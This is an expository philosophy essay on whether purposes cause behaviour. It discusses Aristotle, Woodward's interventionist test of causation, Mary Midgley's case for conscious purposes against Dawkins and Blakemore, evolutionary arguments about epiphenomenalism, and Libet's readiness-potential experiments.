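# Purpose in living things and machines: whether purposes make a difference to how a system works

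## What it means to say that a purpose causes something

Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, is the explanation of a thing or an action by the end it serves. This is how people explain one another's actions and how biologists explain hearts, kidneys and feathers. A purpose is the end for which someone does something or for which a thing exists, and it need not be conscious. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether purposes are among the causes of what happens or only a convenient way to describe it. The British philosopher Mary Midgley, among others, took conscious purposes to be real causes. Critics hold that physical mechanisms cause everything that happens, and that a list of causes would be complete without purposes.

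### One action, two explanations

Rain starts while a woman is working at her desk, and she gets up and shuts the window. If asked why, she will say that she wanted to keep the rain off her papers. A physiologist could instead say that the sound of the rain reached her ears, nerve cells in her brain fired in a certain pattern, signals ran down her spinal cord, the muscles of her legs and arms contracted, and the window closed.

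Two explanations compete when they give rival answers to the same question, as when two doctors attribute the same fever to different infections. Her explanation and the physiologist's may not compete, because each supports predictions that the other does not readily supply. An onlooker can use hers to predict that she will move the papers or throw a coat over them if the window jams, and the physiologist's to predict what would happen if a nerve in her arm were damaged.

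Critics argue that the two explanations do compete. If every movement in the sequence has a sufficient physical cause, her purpose seems to contribute nothing, and her answer doesn't seem to identify a real cause. Whether this argument works depends on what a cause is and on what her purpose is. One of those patterns of firing may be the same thing as her aim of keeping the papers dry, in which case the physiologist has described her purpose without using the word.

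### Final causes, and how physics lost them

Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, would not have seen purposes as competing with other causes, because he thought one explanation could use several kinds of cause together. He took a cause to be whatever answers a "why?" question about the world, and he counted four kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains them using a bronze statue. The material cause is the bronze the statue is made of, and the formal cause is its shape. The efficient cause is the source of the change, for which Aristotle prefers to name the art of bronze-casting rather than the individual sculptor. The final cause is what the process is for, which here is the finished statue. The sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould and melts the metal in order to produce it.

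Aristotle named the art of sculpture, rather than the sculptor, as the cause of a statue. This gave him an explanation by ends that does not depend on anyone's beliefs or desires, so he could apply it to nature, where he thought there were none.

Aristotle had to defend explanation by purpose when he applied it to nature. In his *Physics* he considers an opponent who points out that rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water. The corn may grow as a result, but it does not rain for the sake of the corn. The opponent suggests that teeth could be explained the same way. Material processes make front teeth sharp and molars broad, animals with such teeth survive and animals without them die, and it is a coincidence that the teeth suit the food. Aristotle replies that coincidence cannot explain a regularity, and that teeth come up this way in animal after animal and regularly match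 what the animal needs. He concludes that they grow so for biting and chewing. According to the entry, this is an argument to the best explanation and not a proof. Natural selection now offers another explanation of the same regularity, and the opponent's remark about survival comes surprisingly close to it. Aristotle did not deny the material processes. He thought they had to take place for the end to come about, but that they did not explain the result alone.

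Natural philosophers of the seventeenth century were less willing to explain things by their purposes. Francis Bacon, in *The New Organon* (1620), accepted the division of causes into four kinds but wrote that the final cause "rather corrupts than advances the sciences", except in the study of human action. He thought that the human mind cannot stop looking for something further back, and so seizes on final causes, which have to do with human nature and not with the universe. René Descartes, in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), excluded purposes from natural science altogether, though he did not argue that nature lacks them. He argued that it would be arrogant to suppose that human beings can share in God's plans, and that inquiry should therefore keep to efficient causes.

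So neither Bacon nor Descartes had shown that purposes do nothing. Bacon's exception covers the woman at the window, and Descartes's argument concerns what people can know. Physiology did not clearly rule out purposes either. The English physician William Harvey established the motion of the heart and blood by experiment, without claiming to have found the final cause of the circulation. Many contemporaries, including Descartes, saw this as a turn away from purposes. But the chemist Robert Boyle thought the same work fit his view that mechanical and purposive explanations of living things are compatible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) recounts.

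In ordinary use, "cause" came to mean what Aristotle would have called an efficient cause, something that brings about its effect and normally comes before it. Anyone who now calls a purpose a cause has to explain how a purpose could be an efficient cause.

### The goal that has not happened yet

When the woman stands up, the result she wants, dry papers, is still in the future, and an event that has not happened cannot make her stand. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of a kidney, which must already be part of the body before it can filter blood, and asks how filtering blood can then explain why it is there. This is usually called the problem of backwards causation. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed it in 1988 among four reasons why teleology remains controversial in biology. The other three complaints were that teleology brings in a special life force, conflicts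 with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none.

The second half of the problem, which is arguably worse, is that the goal may never be reached. Suppose the window sticks and the rain ruins the woman's papers. She still got up *to keep her papers dry*, and that is still the right explanation of her getting up, although the papers never end up dry. Allowing causes to come after their effects would not help, because the event that would have to be the cause never happens.

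A few philosophers accept backwards causation. Poreba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, distinguishes several meanings of teleology and argues that they all depend on it. Poreba proposes understanding the future causes in probabilistic terms, rather than as ordinary events, such as a window closing, that affect earlier ones. This may ease the problem of goals that are never reached, since an outcome can be probable and still not occur. But the probability that the papers will stay dry is a present probability, and it depends on present facts, including the rain, the window, and what the woman is inclined to do. It is hard to see what future causes would add to those facts.

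Most philosophers and biologists who want to keep purposes therefore look for a cause that comes before the outcome, and there are four main candidates. A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps to guide behaviour towards it, as the woman's thought of dry papers might. A feedback mechanism measures the gap between the present state and a target state and corrects behaviour to reduce it, as the steering of a homing torpedo does. The third candidate is a history of selection. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped their owners to survive and reproduce. The fourth is the organisation of a living body, whose parts depend on one another for their upkeep. A heart, for example, helps to supply its own cells with oxygen by pumping blood.

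All four lie in the present or the past, and none requires the goal to be reached. They are otherwise very different, and a system can have one without the rest. A torpedo, for example, has feedback but no ancestors. Even when a system has one of them, a test of causation is needed to show that it makes a difference to anything.

### Woodward's test

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of such a test, which he describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. It starts from the common-sense idea that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way should change Y. More exactly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X.

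Woodward's own example is a barometer. When the needle drops, a storm often follows, so anyone who sees a low reading has reason to expect one. Now suppose someone opens the case and moves the needle by hand. No storm comes. Needle and storm go together because both depend on atmospheric pressure, and moving the needle by hand cuts its tie to the pressure. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced a notation that keeps the two situations apart. Writing P for probability and "do" for an intervention:

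P(storm | needle low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but the needle does not cause the storm, because moving it by hand would not change the chance of one. Changing the air pressure would change that chance, so pressure counts as a cause.

Woodward gives four conditions for intervening on X "in the right way". The intervention must take complete control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer set its value. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not result from something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were. Experimenters most often violate the second condition. For example, patients who swallow a useless pill may recover because someone is treating them, in which case giving the pill changes the outcome although the pill itself does nothing.

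In the window example, let X be whether the woman wants the papers dry or does not care about them, and let Y be whether she gets up. Suppose only her aim changes, while the rain, the open window and the strength of her legs stay the same. If she would then stay in her chair, her aim is a cause of her getting up. Whatever changes her aim must not also affect whether she gets up in some other way. A colleague who shouts "Leave the papers!" might keep her in her seat by startling her, and then her staying there would not show whether her aim made a difference.

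Changing the future outcome in the same way gives a different result. If someone jams the window beforehand without her knowledge, the papers will get wet whatever she does, but she still gets up exactly as before. Because her movement changes with her aim but not with the outcome, the represented goal, rather than the goal itself, is a candidate for the cause.

A backup can hide a cause's effect, which matters for anything that pursues a goal. Woodward describes a trait produced by one set of genes, with a second, normally inactive set that switches on and produces the same trait if the first fails. Disabling the first set changes nothing visible, even though it had been producing the trait. To detect its effect, the geneticist has to hold the second set inactive and then vary the first. Goal-directed behaviour has many such backups, because it keeps tending to one outcome and adjusts when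 something obstructs it. If the woman also hates draughts, she might have got up anyway, and to find out whether the papers mattered one would first have to remove the draught.

The physiologist's account need not make the woman's aim redundant. Woodward thinks it very plausible that when a large-scale causal claim is true, something more fundamental explains why. If giving patients a drug would make more of them recover, some biochemistry will explain why, and nobody concludes from this that the drug doesn't work. Similarly, there can be a neural explanation of why a change in the woman's aim would change what she does.

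The parallel with a drug is imperfect. A drug comes before the chemical steps it causes, whereas an aim and the brain state underlying it are present together, so nobody can change a person's aim without also changing her brain. A critic can therefore reply that the change in the brain caused what followed and that the aim was an epiphenomenon, something that has causes but no effects of its own. This reply loses its force if the aim consists in that brain state, because there is then no separate aim that could lack effects. If the aim is something further, the reply has force, and Woodward's test alone cannot answer it.

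Some philosophers require more of a cause than Woodward does. On one rival theory, a cause must be linked to its effect by a continuous process that carries energy, momentum or something similar. A gardener who forgets to water a plant does not cause its death on that theory, but he does by Woodward's test, because the plant would have lived if he had watered it. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects that the manipulation view takes one mark of causation among several and lets it override the others. The objection matters here because purposes pass Woodward's test more easily than they would pass one that required a transfer of energy. Woodward's test still rules some things out, including the barometer and the dry papers of the future. It is also close to the standard by which researchers judge whether a medicine works, and it would be strange to hold purposes to a stricter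 one. Woodward (2015) defends the account as a contribution to method rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is, which is a more modest and probably safer claim.

The test works only where it makes sense to talk about changing the purpose. Pearl remarks that causality disappears from a model once it includes the whole universe, because nothing is left outside to intervene. The test therefore can't show whether the universe as a whole has a purpose. It is easier to apply to the aims of a woman at a desk, because something outside her can change them.

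### Three questions about a purpose

Much of the disagreement over teleology comes from treating three questions as one. Is it useful to explain a system by a purpose? Is the purpose a cause of what happens? And is the purpose original, meaning the system has it in its own right, or derived, meaning the system has it only because a maker or user gave it?

Describing a system in terms of purposes can be useful even if the purposes are not real or do not cause anything. Immanuel Kant thought that human beings inevitably understand living things as though they had purposes, but that these purposes are only apparent, a product of our limited powers of understanding. He may have been wrong, but his two claims are consistent. Similarly, a barometer is useful for predicting storms even though it does not cause them.

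A machine's state can also cause something without the machine having a purpose of its own. When someone sets an alarm clock for six, the setting is a real state of the clock, and it passes Woodward's test because moving it to seven by hand would change when the bell rings. Yet the purpose of waking someone at six belongs to the sleeper. Descartes drew on a similar intuition about praise, though praise and purpose are different matters. He observed that nobody praises an automaton for moving as its designer meant it to, since it could not have done otherwise; people praise the designer, who acted freely.

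The contrast between original and derived purpose is old, though it has gone by other names. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the world and everything alive in it, and the goal that living things strive towards lies outside them. For Aristotle, a growing animal's goal and the source of its growth are both within the animal. Kant, on the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg's reading, thought that organisms' ability to regenerate and reproduce leads people to attribute to them a natural purposiveness that artefacts lack.

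None of this yields a simple rule for telling original purposes from derived ones. A purpose can be original even if it came from outside, since otherwise very few would be. The woman may look after her papers only because her employer told her to, and she may have learned from her parents to do as employers ask, but she is still the one who wants the papers dry.

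## Napoleon's decision: Midgley's case for conscious purposes

In *The Myths We Live By* (2003), Midgley asks the reader to picture someone working on a problem that demands careful attention and will eventually lead to action. This is a harder case than getting up to shut a window, which takes so little thought that a critic might say it would happen in much the same way without any. Her examples include Einstein, Jane Austen, a Mafia boss organising a robbery, and Napoleon planning a campaign. If Napoleon settles on Russia over an afternoon, his army will march there rather than into Andorra or the Outer Hebrides.

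Midgley argued that Napoleon's thinking affects where his army goes. This may seem too obvious to need an argument, but she made one because she believed that some prominent scientists denied it.

### Dawkins's vehicles and Blakemore's brain

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in the preface to *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that human beings are "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve" their genes. Midgley took this to imply that people's thoughts do not decide where they go, since a car has no purposes and goes where its driver takes it. She also found the metaphor confused. People call a hypnotised man passive by contrast with a man who knows what he is doing. If nobody ever acts, that contrast cannot be drawn, and it makes no sense to call the genes the drivers either.

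The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore gave the brain the role that Dawkins had given to genes, and Midgley found his view rather more persuasive than Dawkins's. In *The Mind Machine* (1988), Blakemore wrote that the brain is a machine that "alone accounts for all our actions". He argued that choosing a spouse or deciding to rob a bank is the result of a causal chain that goes back to the beginning of life. People feel that they are in control, but in his view the brain produces that feeling too. He concluded that it makes no scientific sense to distinguish sharply between acts that come from conscious attention and those that come from reflexes, disease or brain damage.

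Midgley objected that this turns the brain into a separate agent, a sort of hypnotist who controls the person. People think with their brains, just as they see with their eyes and walk with their legs. She also thought that much of social life depends on the distinction Blakemore wanted to blur. People need to know whether someone who harmed them meant to, or was drunk, psychotic or being blackmailed.

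Midgley suspected that Blakemore used the word "alone" to exclude one particular cause of action, conscious thought, because he associated it with the immaterial soul that Descartes had supposed to steer the body. Later scientists dropped the soul and kept the bodily machine, which left nobody to make decisions. Blakemore can hardly have meant that nothing except the brain helps to bring about an action, since his own causal chain starts billions of years before there were brains. That claim would also be wrong, because Napoleon's choice depended partly on the state of Europe, the options open to him and what he had learned about war.

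Midgley agreed with Blakemore that no soul drives the brain, but they disagreed about whether conscious thought is among the causes of what people do. In her view, the whole person acts, and the brain is one of that person's working parts. She held that acting freely and deliberately means acting with attention and awareness of what one is doing, rather than absent-mindedly or under hypnosis.

Midgley first replies to Blakemore that neurologists treat the difference between a deliberate movement and a reflex as central when they examine patients. Without that difference, she argues, *On the Origin of Species* might be the result of a series of spasms. This is not quite fair to Blakemore, who denied only that the line is sharp, and Midgley admits that it isn't. She also quotes his sentence twice, first with "conscious attention" and then with "conscious intention". These are different, since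 a person can attend closely to their own sneeze without intending it.

Still, the difference she points to is causal, and Woodward's test can detect it. If Napoleon were told that there would be no fodder for his horses, he might put off the campaign. A patient's knee will jerk when the hammer lands even if he has been told that the doctor no longer wants to see it jerk. Deliberate acts change with what a person believes and wants, in a way that reflexes do not. But someone who thinks that beliefs and wants are brain processes can accept all of this, and Blakemore presumably would have.

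### Many maps of one world

Midgley traced the opposing view to a mistake about explanation. Seventeenth-century scientists believed that all real causation consisted of collisions between solid particles, so only physics dealt with reality, and all other subjects with appearances. Physicists have since given up the idea of such particles, but Midgley thought biologists and social scientists were slower to give up the idea that one science must underlie all the others.

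Midgley argues instead for pluralism about explanation. People ask many kinds of question about a human action and need different methods to answer them. She compares the methods to different maps of one country, and to lines of sight that converge on Napoleon as he sits thinking. An observer first tries to follow Napoleon's reasoning as Napoleon himself understands it. A military or economic historian may fill any gaps. People start to wonder about a brain tumour only if the plan seems crazy. Normally the observer takes a working brain for granted, along with the rest of the body, and explains the decision without knowing anything about Napoleon's neurons.

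Some accounts are still better than others. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth could not have stayed warm for as long as Darwin's theory required. Both men were describing the same planet, so they could not both be right, and the physics had to change after the discovery of nuclear reactions. Midgley's pluralist therefore has to reconcile the maps wherever they conflict, but need not merge them into one.

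Midgley also did not think that one kind of explanation is fundamental for all purposes. If someone wants to know whether Einstein's brain was unusual, the anatomy is fundamental. But a neurologist who knew no physics could study that brain forever and learn nothing about relativity. She was just as critical of the opposite reduction, which holds that the state of physics in Einstein's day left him only one possible next step, because it too picks out a single pattern and neglects everything else.

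A critic can accept that explanations by purpose are true, useful and perhaps indispensable, and still hold that neurons, not purposes, are the causes. A barometer, similarly, can be useful to a forecaster without causing storms. Midgley herself says that her converging lines are points of view, not forces acting on the thinker. Her pluralism is therefore a reply to people who think a neural explanation makes a purposive one false or pointless, but not to those who accept both explanations and ask which one identifies the cause.

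Midgley's remark about Einstein's brain could be the start of an answer. She observes that thinkers do not pass on their ideas by sending out diagrams of their brains, and that people with physically different brains can understand those ideas. Suppose Napoleon explains his plan to his marshals. Their brains differ from his and from one another's in many details, yet they all march to the same river. If the plan had been to march to a different river, they would have gone there instead. If some of a marshal's neurons had been arranged differently but he had still understood the plan, he would have marched to the same place. By Woodward's test, the plan is at least as good a candidate for the cause of the march as any exact pattern of neural firing.

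This argument goes further than pluralism, but it has two limits. First, each marshal still has some brain state that is sufficient for what he does, so a critic can use the causal exclusion argument, which holds that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a purpose. The second limit, which matters more for Midgley, is that the argument concerns the content of the plan, which could guide the marshals equally well whether it was on a sheet of paper or in a conscious mind. The argument supports the claim that represented goals are causes, but Midgley wanted to show that *conscious* thought is a cause.

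### The argument from natural selection

Sometimes Midgley, speaking to Sheila Heti in *An Interview with Mary Midgley*, treated this as something that hardly needs proof. She said it would be odd to claim that a mathematician's thoughts do not affect how his hand moves, and called the idea that consciousness is only ever an effect "gratuitous metaphysics". But in her chapter on action she also gave an argument, and it has the following steps:

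1. Conscious thought is normal and central in human beings, and natural selection made it so.
2. Natural selection can favour only what has effects.
3. If conscious thought is an epiphenomenon, it has no effects.
4. So if conscious thought is an epiphenomenon, natural selection did not make it normal and central.
5. So conscious thought is not an epiphenomenon.

Midgley adds that practical thinking evolved because it is useful for producing well-judged action. The third step is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first two.

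The American philosopher and psychologist William James had used similar reasoning more than a century earlier against the biologist T. H. Huxley. In 1874 Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which the engine produces but which has no effect on the engine. James had once drafted a defence of such a theory but never published it. He had turned against the view by the time of *Are We Automata?* (1879), and described it as treating consciousness like a passenger who may stay on board but may not touch the helm.

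James argued that consciousness developed gradually through the animal series, as useful organs do, and he set out to find its use. If acid touches a headless frog's skin, its legs twitch reliably. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres will crawl up a tilted hand but never jump off. With an intact brain, the frog may leap, croak, sink or swim, and no physiologist can predict which. James inferred that a complex brain is more flexible but less reliable. It responds to such slight causes that, left to itself, it would be as likely to do the crazy thing as the sane one, like thrown dice. He suggested that consciousness loads the dice by comparing the possibilities and attending to one, which strengthens the nerve process behind it. This would explain why people are most intensely conscious when they hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and hardly conscious at all of what they do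 from habit.

James's theory of what consciousness might be for is attractive, but Huxley could reply that the brain process underlying attention makes some actions more likely than others, and that the feeling of attending merely accompanies it. James also assumed that a complicated physical system would behave more or less at random without consciousness to guide it. That is doubtful, because a feedback mechanism can steer a complicated machine quite reliably.

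### The polar bear's coat

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave what has become the standard reply to arguments like Midgley's. He was defending the view that qualia, which are properties of experience such as the hurtfulness of pain or the look of red, have no effects on the physical world. *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) uses the example of the polar bear, which evolved a thick coat because warmth helps it survive in the Arctic. The coat's weight slows the bear down, but the bear could not have the warmth without the weight. Jackson concludes that Darwin's theory implies only that an evolved trait is either useful or a by-product of something useful. Qualia could therefore be by-products of useful brain processes.

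The reply exposes an ambiguity in Midgley's argument. Natural selection can make a trait normal by favouring it, or by favouring something else that always comes with it. Her first premise, that natural selection made conscious thought normal, has good support only if it covers both cases. Her second premise is true only of traits that selection favours directly. If both premises are read the same way, one of them is false or needs further argument. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, finds the same weakness in a version by the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a useless mind could not have evolved, even though useless features do evolve.

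The coat's weight slows the animal down, whereas Jackson's qualia have no physical effects. This difference does not help Midgley, because if a harmful by-product can survive selection, a harmless one certainly can.

The philosophers Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) also take up the reply in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, suggesting that consciousness may be a spandrel, a term the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used for such by-products. Midgley's own later work gives the reply some support. In *Questions about NeoDarwinism* (2016), the biologist E. G. Leigh reviewed *Are You an Illusion?* (2014), her last attack on reductionism. He shared her preference for a good functional explanation over a mechanical one that nobody can yet supply, but he found her oddly distrustful of natural selection. He reports that she could not see how all the varied features of living things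 relate to survival and reproduction. Anyone who doubts that connection can hardly argue that consciousness must be useful because it evolved.

Jackson also answered the appeal to the obvious. In a Western, Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. The projector and the film produce both images, but someone who knew nothing about film would think the first caused the second. Similarly, the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry that follows it might both come from an event in the brain.

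Jackson, however, defended a narrower claim than the one Midgley attacked. He said explicitly that he was not denying that mental states have effects, only that their felt qualities do. On his view, Napoleon's decision may well have sent the army into Russia, even if what it was like for Napoleon to make it contributed nothing. Midgley moves between mental states and their felt qualities. Jackson does not contradict what she says about practical thinking, but he does contradict her claim that inner experience is as real as stones or electrons.

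Jackson thought qualia were something extra because of a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room. He argued that she would still learn something when she first saw a ripe tomato, so the physical facts could not be all the facts. He later changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he calls the intuition that Mary learns something new about the world strong but mistaken. This removes his own motive for believing in idle qualia, but it does not repair the argument from natural selection, because the point about the polar bear's coat concerns evolution and holds whatever Mary learns.

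### Why burning hurts

The coat example does not answer James's second argument so easily. Harmful things such as burns, suffocation and hunger feel bad, while beneficial things such as eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this match. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and, by James's estimate, die within four or five minutes. If feelings have no effect, it is hard to see why burning should not be pleasant and breathing painful, since the animal would behave the same way regardless.

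Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that Jackson's reply misses this point. James accepted that some feelings are by-products, and thought the paralysing fear of heights was one because it varies so much from person to person and does more harm than good. But the basic pains and pleasures form a complex pattern that is much the same in everyone, and they fit the state of the body precisely. A broken leg hurts more than a pulled hair, and thirst brings a desire for water in particular. Biologists treat such complexity and precision as signs that selection has shaped a trait for its effects. Klein gives the example of the Australian triggerplant, which has a hidden column that swings up and dabs pollen on a visiting insect, and whose parts fit together too well for anyone to suppose they did so by accident.

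But the feelings could fit without selection having shaped them. Suppose brain states produce feelings in a regular way, so that a state that registers greater injury produces worse pain. Selection would then only have to shape the brain states, and the feelings would follow in all their detail. It is harder to explain why pain is attached to the brain states that make an animal withdraw and not to the ones that make it approach.

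James's argument can be put in terms of probability. Let "match" mean that pain goes with harm and pleasure with benefit, in animals that have evolved by natural selection. He needs this to be true:

P(match | feelings affect behaviour) > P(match | feelings do not affect behaviour)

The philosopher Joseph Corabi, whose objection Mørch sets out, denies this. Even if feelings affect behaviour, they could do so in different ways. If pain made animals approach things, natural selection would have favoured animals that found food painful. To predict the match, James must add that pain causes avoidance in particular. An epiphenomenalist can predict it without assuming more than James does, by adding that whatever brain process causes avoidance also produces pain. The view that pain simply is a brain process has no advantage either, because its defenders must add that this process causes avoidance.

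Mørch accepts this objection against the usual forms of physicalism and the usual theories on which a separate mind acts on the body. She thinks the argument can still succeed if pain makes creatures avoid things *because of how it feels*. If being painful is by nature a reason to get away, we should expect pain to match harm, and no special law has to link them. This has some plausibility, since it is hard to imagine someone who feels agony at every breath and goes on breathing contentedly, though an epiphenomenalist has to allow that such a person is possible. But Mørch's view is a substantial theory about the powers of experience, which Midgley never argued for, and Mørch says it may not be fully compatible with physicalism. It also concerns pains and pleasures that matter to survival, and has little bearing on Napoleon's choice of Russia over Andorra, which had no special feeling that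 natural selection could have matched to it.

Natural selection therefore gives good reason to believe that whatever does the practical thinking in human beings makes a difference to what they do. It gives much weaker reason to believe that the conscious side of that thinking makes a difference beyond that made by the accompanying brain processes. Midgley could reply that the two are not separate. On her account, thinking is something a living human being does, as natural as digestion, and a person is not a mind and a body joined together. If Napoleon's conscious deliberation and the activity of his brain are one process, selection could not have favoured one without the other, and deliberation cannot be a by-product of itself. This is probably her best answer to epiphenomenalism. But it depends on the unity of the person, which the argument from natural selection does not support, and the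 Jackson of 1982 would have said that it still left out the felt quality of the deliberation.

### Foxes, rats and seeds

James thought that nothing without consciousness could have a goal at all. A locomotive, he wrote, will carry its train through an open drawbridge as readily as anywhere else. Midgley, in *Purpose, Meaning & Darwinism* (2009), took almost the opposite view. Dawkins had stated that the universe has, at bottom, no design and no purpose. She replied that it plainly contains purposes, because it contains people, and that people are not the only things that have them. Anyone watching a human being, a fox and a rat struggle in a trap can see that all three are trying to get out, though they use different means and think about it differently, if the animals think about it at all. Seeds that germinate under paving stones grow round them, or through the gaps, or lift them out of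 the way.

For Midgley, these all involve "persistent, systematic striving till a particular end is achieved", and conscious planning is a rare and elaborate form of it. She held that purposes are natural properties that appear when living things become complex enough to have them, just as there were no aeronautical properties until something flew. Physicists do not use the concept of purpose, but they are not trying to explain life.

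One reader, Peter Ellway, complained in Philosophy Now's *Letters* that Midgley had used the word "purpose" without defining it. He would have called an acorn's growth teleological and kept "purpose" for creatures with at least some kind of mind. The complaint as stated is mistaken, because the article contains the phrase about persistent striving and also describes purposive behaviour as "striving to achieve goals". But these definitions do not help much, because "striving" and "goal" are so close in meaning to "purpose" that anyone unsure whether a seed has purposes will be equally unsure whether it strives.

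Persistence is easier to observe than purpose, but the two are different. Napoleon might decide to invade Russia in the evening and drop the idea at breakfast, and he would still have had the purpose overnight. Water running downhill flows persistently around paving stones, but few people would say that it is trying to reach the sea.

The definition also makes it hard to claim that purposes are causes. If the fox's purposiveness is its persistent effort, it cannot also cause that effort, any more than a man's limp causes him to walk unevenly. The cause would have to be something in the fox that stays the same while it digs, bites and pulls, and whose removal would stop all three. Fear or a wish to be outside might be such a cause, and one could test this by seeing whether a fox that felt safe in the trap would stop trying to get out. In a seedling, the obvious candidates are its responses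 to gravity and light. An experimenter can interfere with those too, and the seedling will grow differently. But Ellway doubted that these responses amount to a purpose, and calling the growth "striving" does not answer him.

The letters also discussed whether the universe has a purpose. Ellway thought it obvious that Dawkins had meant the universe as a whole, not the creatures in it. Another reader, Les Reid, accused Midgley of inferring a cosmic purpose from human ones, and pointed out that the universe does not have a currency just because humans do. Reid's logic is sound, but Midgley was more tentative than he allowed. She said that if Spinoza was right that the world is made of a single stuff, both mental and physical, a tendency towards goals throughout nature would not be surprising. Her more modest claim, that purposes exist and are part of nature, does not depend on a cosmic purpose.

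The biochemist Steve Brewer wrote to Philosophy Now in support of Midgley. He argued that natural selection can produce more complex animals only if animals care about their own survival. But he added that for science it makes no difference whether an organism really cares, as long as it acts as if it did. That concession raises the same difficulty as the polar bear's coat. A seedling that acts as if it cared will get past the paving stone whether or not it cares, so its success is no evidence that caring contributed to it.

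## A finger movement: do intentions come too late?

A plan can affect what an army does only if it comes before the march, as Napoleon's clearly did. The order is less obvious for small, quick movements. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported that when people move a hand on a whim, brain activity starts to build up about a third of a second before they are aware of wanting to move. Many people have concluded that conscious intentions come too late to cause such movements, and perhaps to cause anything.

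### Libet's experiment

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) uses data from five students. Each looked at the centre of a small round screen while a spot of light moved around it like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. The student let the spot complete one turn, then flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. The experimenters asked them not to plan the moment, but to "let the urge to act appear on its own". A few seconds later, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

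Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered in 1965. It is too faint to measure reliably in a single trial, so the experimenters averaged it over 40 movements at a time. The average times were:

| Event | Milliseconds before the muscle became active |
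|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,025 |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 |
| Student is aware of wanting to move | 204 |
| Student is aware of actually moving | 86 |

The readiness potential came before the reported wish to move in every series, though the lead varied. In five of the series without planning, it began only about 270 milliseconds before the movement, so its average lead over the wish was less than a tenth of a second. To test how accurately people can use such a clock, the experimenters also gave the students faint pulses on the hand at random moments. The students reported these pulses as coming about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for that error usually makes the readiness potential's lead slightly longer.

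Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least prepares to start it, before the person knows of any decision. Haggard and Libet later wrote that if the conscious intention follows the start of the readiness potential, the intention "must be a consequence of brain activity, rather than the cause of it".

Earlier brain activity can cause the conscious wish to move, and the wish can still cause the movement, just as a domino knocked over by one neighbor knocks over the next. The wish would play no part only if the earlier brain activity reached the muscle by a route that bypassed it. Testing this would require changing the wish and seeing whether the hand still moved, but Libet's experiment only recorded the order of events.

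Libet himself allowed for conscious control in two cases. He thought a person could still veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and his students did report urges that they had suppressed. He also said that his results did not rule out conscious control where people deliberate before they act, which would cover Napoleon. The veto has since met the same objection as the wish. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) asked people to choose freely between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly, and found that earlier brain activity predicted decisions to hold back. This is a problem only for someone who expects a conscious decision to arise without earlier brain activity. If deciding is something a brain does, brain activity will precede every decision, including the ones that make a difference.

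The students had also formed another intention, well before any readiness potential, when they agreed to move their hands. *The performance of mind*, published in 2026, points out that this conscious decision was already in place, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. If the experimenters had called off the session, no hands would have moved. Libet's experiment therefore bears on why people move at one instant rather than another when they have already decided to move and have no reason to prefer any instant.

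### Noise that looks like a decision

For decades, most researchers assumed that the readiness potential showed the brain preparing to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of it could be noise. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. When someone has agreed to move soon but has no cue for when, the brain may hold its motor activity close to the level that triggers a movement until a random fluctuation carries it over.

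In their model the level of activity, *x*, changes a little in each short step of time, Δt:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

*I* is a constant push upwards, which represents the general demand to move soon. The leak, *k*, pulls activity back down, more strongly the higher it gets. The last term is noise, where *ξ* is a fresh random number at each step and *c* scales it. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) reuse the model in *Probing for intentions*, with *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, activity would level off where the push and the leak balance, at *I*/*k* = 0.22. This is near the threshold but below it, so the person moves only when noise carries activity the rest of the way.

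Noise could produce a smooth rise lasting a second or more because of how researchers calculate the readiness potential. They take the recordings that end in a movement, line them up at the movement and average them. On this model, those are the recordings in which activity happened to reach the threshold. Activity changes gradually, so in most of them it was climbing towards the end, and the average climbs too. Someone who averaged a river's level over the days before each of its floods would also see a steady rise, even if the river had often started to rise like that and then fallen back.

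Libet and colleagues considered a model of this general kind in 1983. They argued that something would still have to start pushing activity upwards when the readiness potential begins, and that this would be the unconscious beginning of the act. In Schurger's model, however, the push is present throughout the trial, and the apparent starting point comes from selecting and averaging the recordings.

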